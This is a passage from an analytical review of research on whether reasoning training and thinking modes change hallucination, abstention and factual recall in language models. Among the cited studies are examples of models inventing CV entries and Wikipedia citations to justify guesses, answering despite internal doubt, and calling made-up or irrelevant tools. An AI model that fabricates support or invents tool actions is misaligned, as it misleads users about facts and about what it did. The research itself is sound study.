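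The paper's evidence about uncertainty inside the network looks unreliable. A model's internal activations might reflect uncertainty that its answers don't show. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at the end of a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. For the distilled Llama 8B model, for example, they report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. But those are exactly the pair's TriviaQA scores, and nine of the ten probe results match the models' own scores. The reported probe accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, but a probe that always predicted that the model would answer incorrectly would be right about 84.5% of the time. Most likely someone entered the test scores in place of the probe results.

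### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 on other tests

R1 looks much worse in Li and Ng (2025), *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which compares six pairs of models on tests designed to catch false statements. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. A judge model rates whether each answer to these questions is truthful. The part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the model has to pick the correct one. R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests.

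In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared the same two models on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. They split each answer into separate claims and checked the claims against web search results. The table also includes their result and one from *DeepSeek-R1* on a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA.

| Test | What the score counts | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
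| SimpleQA | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Correct answers | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval | Correct choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| Six long-form sets | Claims that the search results support | 55.0% | 44.7% |

These results are compatible because a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer on SimpleQA but counts as truthful on TruthfulQA. A model that answers more often can therefore gain on SimpleQA and lose on TruthfulQA, much as o3 gained accuracy on PersonQA while hallucinating more. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Li and Ng report how often R1 and V3 declined to answer, so it is unknown whether R1 followed the same pattern.

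Chen and colleagues found that R1's long answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's, 27.0 on average against 30.7, and that a smaller share of R1's claims were supported. R1's lower accuracy was therefore not just a result of saying more. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, made more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, 27.3 against 21.9, but the
share of its claims that were supported was lower, 38.3% against 51.4%. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, still preferred the reasoning models' answers, R1's in 55% of comparisons and QwQ's in 68%.

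R1's HaluEval score is harder to believe. Random guessing would score 50%, so R1's 51.8% implies that a model that scored 79% on TriviaQA could barely tell a true answer from a false one. The distilled 7B Qwen model scored 11.6%, which a model guessing at random would reach by giving a usable answer to only about 23% of questions. A better-informed model would need even fewer usable answers. Unless these models systematically preferred the false answer, Li and Ng must have counted many incomplete or badly formatted outputs as hallucinations. They also ran all the models at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which produces unlikely words more often than the 0.6 that both DeepSeek and Yao and colleagues used for R1.

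Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. The most common cause was mistaken reasoning steps, followed by answers that contradicted sound reasoning, a mismatch that Yao and colleagues also describe. In other cases R1 reached the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning. Li and Ng did not examine the questions that only R1 got right, so we can't tell from their sample whether V3 makes these errors less often overall.

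OpenAI's o1 was an exception to the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more. It beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training, on all three tests, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval.

### Rewarding true statements during training

Li and Ng blame training that rewards only the final answer, because it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model has become certain of. They add that reinforcement learning needs some randomness to discover better answers, which also makes false ones more likely. Rewarding only the final answer explains how an error can survive training, but not why training would create new ones. The randomness could create new errors, though Li and Ng do not measure how many.

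Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks the sentences in the chain of thought as well as the answer. A verifier model compares each sentence with relevant Wikipedia passages and gives it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For a response with *N* sentences, the total reward is

*R* = *R*(answer) + (1/*N*) × Σ *R*(sentence)

FSPO then adjusts the advantage within each response. Ordinary GRPO might give a false aside in a correct answer an advantage of +1.73. FSPO changes this to −1.73, which makes the aside less likely. It also gives a supported sentence in a wrong answer a positive advantage instead of a negative one.

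Li and Ng used this method to train three small models on 2,000 factual questions, mixed with about 8,000 mathematics problems under the usual reward. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. A model can get better at both mathematics and these factual tests in the same training run.

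All three models started without reasoning training, however, so FSPO did not repair an existing reasoning model. The most informative comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same mixture of questions. GRPO did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, according to curves that Li and Ng plot without giving scores. The HaluEval gain may also come partly from familiarity, since HaluEval took its questions from HotpotQA, one of the two sources of FSPO's factual training questions. HaluEval accuracy stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual examples, and 8,000 lowered the mathematics score.

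For long answers, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone can lead models to evade the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. So they added a reward for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with this combined reward, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

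### Recipe, data or starting model

Yao and colleagues attribute the differences between their groups to the sequence of training stages. But they trained no models themselves, and as Yu and colleagues note in their audit, the data, reward and optimiser changed along with the sequence. For example, DeepMath-Zero's developers trained it on mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 was trained on factual question answering, the skill being tested, in both the second round of fine-tuning and the final round of reinforcement learning.

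The pairs also differ in the kind of earlier model they use, which makes them harder to compare. Seven of the eight pairs with a single training stage start from a pretrained model, but only one of the four pairs with both stages does. (Yao and colleagues label Llama-3.3-70B a base model, but DeepSeek says it started from the chat version.) A pretrained model that sees three worked examples will usually copy their format and guess, which helps its accuracy, while a chat model may decline to answer. The single-stage models may therefore have faced the harder comparison. DeepSeek trained R1 and the V3 chat model from the same pretrained model, so R1 does not descend from the chat model. The Qwen3-32B pair is one set of weights with thinking off and on, so its gain can't come from training. GLM-4-32B is the only clean example of a pretrained model that improved after both stages.

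To keep conditions equal, Yao and colleagues also put the three worked examples into the prompts of the chat and reasoning models. DeepSeek reports that worked examples consistently make R1 perform worse. The models distilled from R1 may share this weakness, so some of their losses could come from the prompt.

The distilled DeepSeek models lost accuracy even though their 800,000 training examples included factual questions. One explanation is that small models learned to state things they didn't know by imitating answers based on facts they didn't have. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may have increased hallucination. The losses fit this explanation fairly well. Averaged over the two tests, the 8B model lost 9.6 points, while the 14B, 32B and 70B models lost between 1.7 and 2.8.

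DeepSeek's scores for each stage of R1's training conflict with the idea that reinforcement learning by itself harms recall. The model scored 17.8% on SimpleQA after the first fine-tuning. The first round of reinforcement learning raised that to 28.2%, the second fine-tuning lowered it to 24.9%, and the second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 30.1%. R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning after pretraining, scored 30.3%. DeepSeek gives no score for the pretrained model, so it is unknown whether this training raised or lowered R1-Zero's score. On the Chinese test, the second fine-tuning raised R1's score from 64.2% to 66.9%, but the second round of reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.7%.

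In a more controlled experiment, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Reasoning*) used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions without any chain of thought. They removed test questions that asked for the same facts as the training questions. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.4% to 59.9% on TriviaQA, while fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 51.8%. SimpleQA scores barely changed. The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32, and with 256 attempts the original models nearly caught up. The training had mostly made facts already in the weights easier to retrieve.

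In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) obtained a similar gain with a chain of thought. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a finished reasoning model from OpenAI, further reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, which raised its score there from 60.1% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning instead raised the score to 63.8%. After its earlier training, the model evidently could have recalled many answers that it did not give.

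DeepMath-Zero also started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and it lost 20 points on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Yang and colleagues achieved a gain, so the training questions are a more likely cause of the loss than reinforcement learning itself. But Yang and colleagues also started from the chat version and used no chain of thought, so the questions were not the only difference between the two experiments.

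## Recalling facts with thinking switched on and off

Nearly all of Yao and colleagues' comparisons were between two models with different weights. Switching thinking on and off in a single model keeps its stored facts the same, and most experiments that do this find that thinking helps recall.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B without web access. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of questions such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. For each question they sampled 100 answers with thinking on and 100 with it off, then calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both tests. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA,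 thinking nearly doubled the score. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that the same model had almost no chance of giving in 100 attempts without it.

The benefit of thinking on SimpleQA doesn't seem to come mainly from breaking questions into steps, since about 90% of the questions need only one. The questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more from thinking than the rest did, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

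### Filler text and related facts

To find out what the extra text contributes, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with thinking off, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so the gain did not come only from being in thinking mode. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation per token, so more tokens give it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but results declined from 4,000 onward.

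With its real chain of thought, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Meaningless text therefore accounted for most of the improvement on a single attempt. Over many attempts, filler did clearly worse than real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered more.

The useful part of the chain of thought seems to be the related facts it contains. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each chain, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This worked considerably better than giving it filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when given the list without the entry that identified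 Birendra as the tenth. When given filler instead, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one thing helps people recall related things. The Nepal example makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is, because a list of nine kings in order nearly reduces the question to who came next.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models store many facts they can't reliably recall. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, with thinking off, could supply it after reading the passage before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played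 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts with thinking off, and 11–12% with thinking on. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points on facts from popular ones.

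These results fit factual priming well, since a model that writes down related facts is rebuilding something like the passage from which it first learned the answer. The contrast between stored and unstored facts comes partly from how they are defined, because a fact that a model can't produce even from the original passage is likely to be hard to reach by any method. The scoring also ignores questions that a model declines to answer, so it can't show whether thinking makes models guess more.

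### False facts on the way to an answer

A model that primes itself can also write down false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains with no false facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared chains of thought for the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against the rate of chains without them, then fitted a line. The slope should be 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates come from as few as ten chains, and random error in the rates on the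 horizontal axis makes a fitted slope fall below 1 even when there is no effect.

Another of their results suggests that the effect within a question is modest. When they kept only the chains that stated some fact, accuracy was 30.2% on SimpleQA and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Also discarding the chains with a false fact raised accuracy to 31.3% and 59.8%. Many questions had few such chains to discard, which limits the possible gain, but question difficulty probably explains much of the original gap.

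Even a reliable difference within questions would only show a correlation, because the model produced the false facts itself. If it confuses two people with the same name early on, that confusion can lead to both a false statement about a birthplace and a wrong final answer, even if the false statement didn't cause the wrong answer. A causal test would insert a false fact into the chain of thought, keep the question the same and check whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses this design, but inserts hints about what to leave out of an answer instead of false facts.

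### Better answers or more answers

Accuracy alone doesn't show how thinking affects the number of wrong answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports both measures. The table shows its SimpleQA results without thinking and with a small amount of thinking, as percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

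| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
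| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

With thinking on, GPT-5 answered more questions, and a much larger share of its answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained nearly ten points of accuracy, but mainly by answering many more questions. The share of its answers that were right barely rose. By contrast, thinking led the two Qwen models to decline far more often, which removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. On FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts, thinking raised the accuracy of all six models, and GPT-5's went from 14.6% to 64.9%.

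Other comparisons show a similar spread. Ma and Hewitt found that thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, but raised a small distilled model's score only from 11.8% to 12.7%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 pairs of settings, and thinking improved accuracy in 18 of them. The average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points, and results ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper attributes the losses largely to more frequent refusals. Thinking gave no benefit on the most obscure facts.

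*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often still write out some reasoning in the answer itself when their thinking mode is disabled, especially on open-ended questions. When this happens, comparing the two modes understates what reasoning contributes.

### Thinking for longer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept thinking on and varied its length. They tested 14 models on 800 SimpleQA questions, 600 FACTS Parametric questions, which reflect what people commonly want to know, and the 824 questions in FRAMES. Most of the OpenAI models ran at low, medium and high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models had thinking budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 1,024 to 4,096. The researchers made the open Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models think longer by adding "Wait" up to twelve times when a model was about to stop. Most prompts told the model to answer only if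 it was sure.

More thinking rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing after that. The Gemini models gained more than six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budget cut their reasoning short.

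Wrong answers often became more common. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. A little thinking had cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 25% to 15%, as the table above shows, but a lot of thinking brought them back to about 24%. GPT-5 still got about twice as many questions right with a lot of thinking as with none. Wrong answers became less common for Grok-3 mini and a distilled Qwen 14B model, falling by more than 12 points for the Qwen model.

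Zhao and colleagues attribute most of these changes to the models' willingness to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort. Of those that Grok-3 mini got wrong only at low effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly. These percentages are less decisive than they seem, because gpt-oss-20b gets so few SimpleQA questions right that it must have declined nearly every question it didn't get wrong at low effort. The totals are better evidence. Right, wrong and unanswered questions add up to 100%, so if wrong answers rise by 25 points while accuracy hardly changes, the share of questions the model declines must fall by about 25 points. o3 differed from o1 in the same way on PersonQA, but here the difference is between effort levels of a single model.

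The chains of thought suggest how more reasoning can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline. Asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI society AAAI, gpt-oss-20b at low effort considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 and then declined to answer. At high effort, it tried several years, settled on 2005, and generated support for that year, first an entry that his CV might contain and then a list purportedly recalled from the society's website. It answered 2005, but the correct year was 1993. Early in its reasoning, it had stated that the fellowships began in 2001, which ruled out the correct year. On a FRAMES question about a video game villain, the same model declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it assembled a plot about a hostile alien ship and attributed it to Wikipedia.

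Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that the eventual wrong answer first appears 17.2% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning is more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appears later by token count. Much more text also follows the guess at high effort. The model can use that text to either test the guess or justify it, and nobody has measured how often it does each.

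The paper also gives a theoretical reason why longer thinking should stop helping. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model's weights contain *I* units of information about which is correct. However long the model thinks, without outside sources,

Pr(not correct) ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

If the weights contain nothing about a fact with 100 possible answers, the model must fail to give the right one at least 85% of the time. This bound doesn't measure how much information a model holds or how much thinking it takes to extract it, so it is compatible with the large gains from switching thinking on. It also counts declining to answer as a failure, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will guess. A further experiment tested GPT-5 mini on difficult research questions. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its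 wrong answers. Without one, accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than ten points.

### Asked for journal articles only

In these experiments a model could usually say that it didn't know. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, removed that option by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, with every field of the reference filled in. Researchers in these areas publish mostly at conferences, so the best-known papers were often not journal articles. Student annotators looked up all 250 references from each model and setting.

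| Share of references | GPT-5.2, off → on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, not in a journal | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely given a journal | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |

One of Niimi's tables gives GPT-5.2's rate of invented papers with thinking off as 8.8%, but his count of 20 out of 250 works out to 8.0%. The models mostly ignored the rule and cited conference papers when thinking was off. They followed it far more often with thinking on, but sometimes did so by giving false publication details. One reference listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article, with an invented issue number and pages.

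Niimi's figures suggest that, with thinking on, legitimate references replaced most of the ones that had broken the rule. This is a milder reading than his own conclusion, that reasoning trades honest rule-breaking for distortion. If the three categories don't overlap, the remaining references were real journal articles, and their share rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from about 21% to 49% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 also gave more fully accurate references with thinking on (166 against 140), while Gemini gave fewer (123 against 158). The distortions are still worrying, because a reader who checks only whether a paper exists will miss them. It is less certain that the models distorted facts they could have recalled correctly, since Niimi did not examine their reasoning or ask them separately where each paper had appeared.

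### Rewarding correct recall

If thinking can retrieve facts that a model otherwise fails to recall, training should be able to make those facts easier to recall. Yang and colleagues found support for this in experiments without a chain of thought. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, their reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 30.2% to 46.4% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B's from 34.6% to 49.6%.

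Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model. They then trained separate models on equal-sized groups of questions. The most useful group consisted of questions that the original model had never got right. These made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on questions that the model usually got right produced 31%.

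This can happen because training samples each question many more times, which occasionally produces the correct answer a model needs to learn from. GRPO then reinforces that answer strongly, because the rarer a success is within its group, the larger its advantage. The trained models also improved on facts outside the training data. Among test questions that the original model failed, they got about half right if the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 samples, and 6–13% if it had never appeared. On SimpleQA, where scores barely changed, correct answers were probably too rare to reinforce.

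The size of the gain depended heavily on the reward. Yang and colleagues normally rewarded an answer if another model judged that it meant the same as the reference. When they instead required the same wording, Llama's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 16.2 points to 2.0. Correct answers in different words no longer received a reward, so the model had far fewer successes to learn from.

Similar training also works when the model still uses its chain of thought. After Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, it also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, neither of which it had trained on. Its average reasoning length grew only from 94 tokens to 107, and it often reached the right answer sooner. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) suggests that retrieval improves in released models too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 24 points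 higher than DeepSeek-V3 on a test of medical codes, but a prompt that guided both models through the hierarchy of codes cut the gap to 7. Much of R1's advantage apparently came from retrieving facts that V3 had also stored.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not inherently damage recall, and its effect depends on what developers reward. But rewarding recall can discourage models from admitting ignorance, which accuracy scores don't show. Yang and colleagues gave wrong answers and admissions of ignorance the same reward, zero, so some of the improvement may come from models answering questions they would previously have declined.

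## Unanswerable questions and missing tools

If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing, a model loses nothing by guessing. Let *p* be its chance of being right, and suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With *c* = 1, answering pays only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and *c* = 3 raises the threshold to 75%.

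*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why models still give false answers after training. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", which supports Artificial Analysis's complaint that tests encourage guessing.

RLVR can apply the same scoring to every update. In the earlier GRPO example, where 4 of 16 answers were right, an "I don't know" would have had the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58. Problems that the model never solves contribute nothing, so only those it sometimes solves discourage it from admitting ignorance. A habit of guessing learned on those problems might explain why o3 answers more questions than o1, but only an experiment can show whether the habit extends to questions that nobody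 could answer.

### Mathematics problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song ran that experiment on four small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained each model with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable. In one problem about subsets, o3-mini replaced the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers".

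The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often, and after training none declined more than 16% of the questions on any of the three tests. Their average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and 20%. Under the strict scoring, a model that explained what was missing but left out the exact phrase "I don't know" counted as having answered.

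Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which they rewarded only the answer "I don't know". The table compares results, in percent, from ordinary training and from training on this mixture. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and AMC 2023 has 40 competition problems.

| Model | UMWP, declined | SelfAware, declined | GSM8K, correct | AMC 2023, correct |
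|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models learned to decline far more often than before, but lost 2 to 5 points on GSM8K and 3 to 8 on the competition problems. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unsolvable problems before it declined reliably. Larger shares reduced accuracy further. With half the problems unsolvable, the pretrained Qwen model's average accuracy on solvable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

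The reward explains some of this loss. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is solvable, and let *p* be its chance of solving the problem if it is. If a tenth of the problems are unsolvable, "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average and an attempt earns 0.9*p*, so giving up earns more whenever *p* is below about 11%. If half are unsolvable, giving up earns more whenever *p* is below 100%. Mixing in unsolvable problems therefore discourages attempts at hard problems as well as impossible ones.

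The unsolvable training problems were all mathematical, so Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every answerable question in their tests was also mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline anything outside mathematics would have done just as well on SelfAware.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered many more kinds of unanswerable question. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, including some with false premises, some about events after a model's training, and some that leave out something essential, such as how much prednisone to give a dog of unstated weight. It measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining.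 A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B and s1.1 (a version of Qwen2.5-32B), abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science. For example, when given only the final question of a word problem, they often made up the missing information. Both models learned to reason by imitating worked examples, so the much-quoted 24% figure is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

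The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Tulu 3*, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that recall fell during the RLVR stage, which used mathematics and checkable instructions, with consistent results in the 8B and 70B models. The fall may partly reflect earlier training, because that data included examples from one of the benchmark's own sources. Still, it agrees with the result from Shi and colleagues, who used different models, different training data and a much narrower definition of declining to answer.

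Longer thinking didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. Changing o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

The models often seem to notice the problem and answer anyway, since their chains of thought expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, without causing many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But if a prompt can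 make a model abstain in the right places, the model must already have some ability to recognise them.

### Calling tools that do not exist

Software agents face a similar problem when a task needs a tool they lack. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics makes models more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests for 296 tools, for tasks such as looking up a restaurant's address or transferring money. In one test, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, counting one as a hallucination if it used or made up a tool, or if it answered a question that the model had no means of answering.

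Yin and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools. Before training, the model's hallucination rates were 34.8% with no tool and 54.7% with an irrelevant one. Both rates rose as its accuracy on mathematics improved. The paper plots the increase but doesn't give the final rates. In one published failure, a user wanted to change a project's end date, and the trained model called a tool for rerouting vehicles, using the project's code as the route name.

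This is close to a controlled test of transfer from mathematics because it compares the same model before and after training. Shi and colleagues also started from this model and found that it declined fewer unanswerable questions after training on different mathematics problems with a different algorithm. It is therefore fairly likely that mathematics training of this kind weakens the model's tendency to say that something can't be done. Nothing in GSM8K reinforces that tendency, since every problem can be solved from the information given.

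Some of the increase on the irrelevant-tool test could come from the wording of the prompts. Yin and colleagues told reasoning models to think before calling functions, but left the instruction to think out of the prompt for other models. The trained model's published response begins with a thinking block and the original model's does not, so the two probably had different prompts. The no-tool test avoids this problem because all models had the same one-line prompt. But in its published example of a failure after mathematics training, the trained model invented an address for a restaurant called Blue Elephant, and the original model also invented an address in response to the same request.

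Yin and colleagues also claim that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning in general. Their evidence comes from training on tool use instead of mathematics. The table gives those results and some of their comparisons between released models, in percent.

| Model | What changed | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | Trained on tool use without thinking | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
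| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | Trained on tool use with thinking | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Chat version → thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

Training with thinking increased hallucination much more than training without it. But the model trained with thinking also learned far more about calling tools, as its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model trained without thinking. Either the thinking or the additional learning could therefore have caused the extra hallucination. Training on GSM8K with and without a chain of thought would have been a better test of the claim about mathematics.

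Switching thinking on in a finished model had a small effect when no tool was available. For Qwen3-8B, the change was about four requests out of 296. The increase was much larger when the model had an irrelevant tool, but the difference in prompts may have contributed to it.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activations before and after the GSM8K training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. This shows that mathematics training changed how the model processes tool requests, but it doesn't show that the change caused the hallucinations. The model trained on tool use invented tools in 90% of cases, even though similarity in its first layers fell only to about 0.87.

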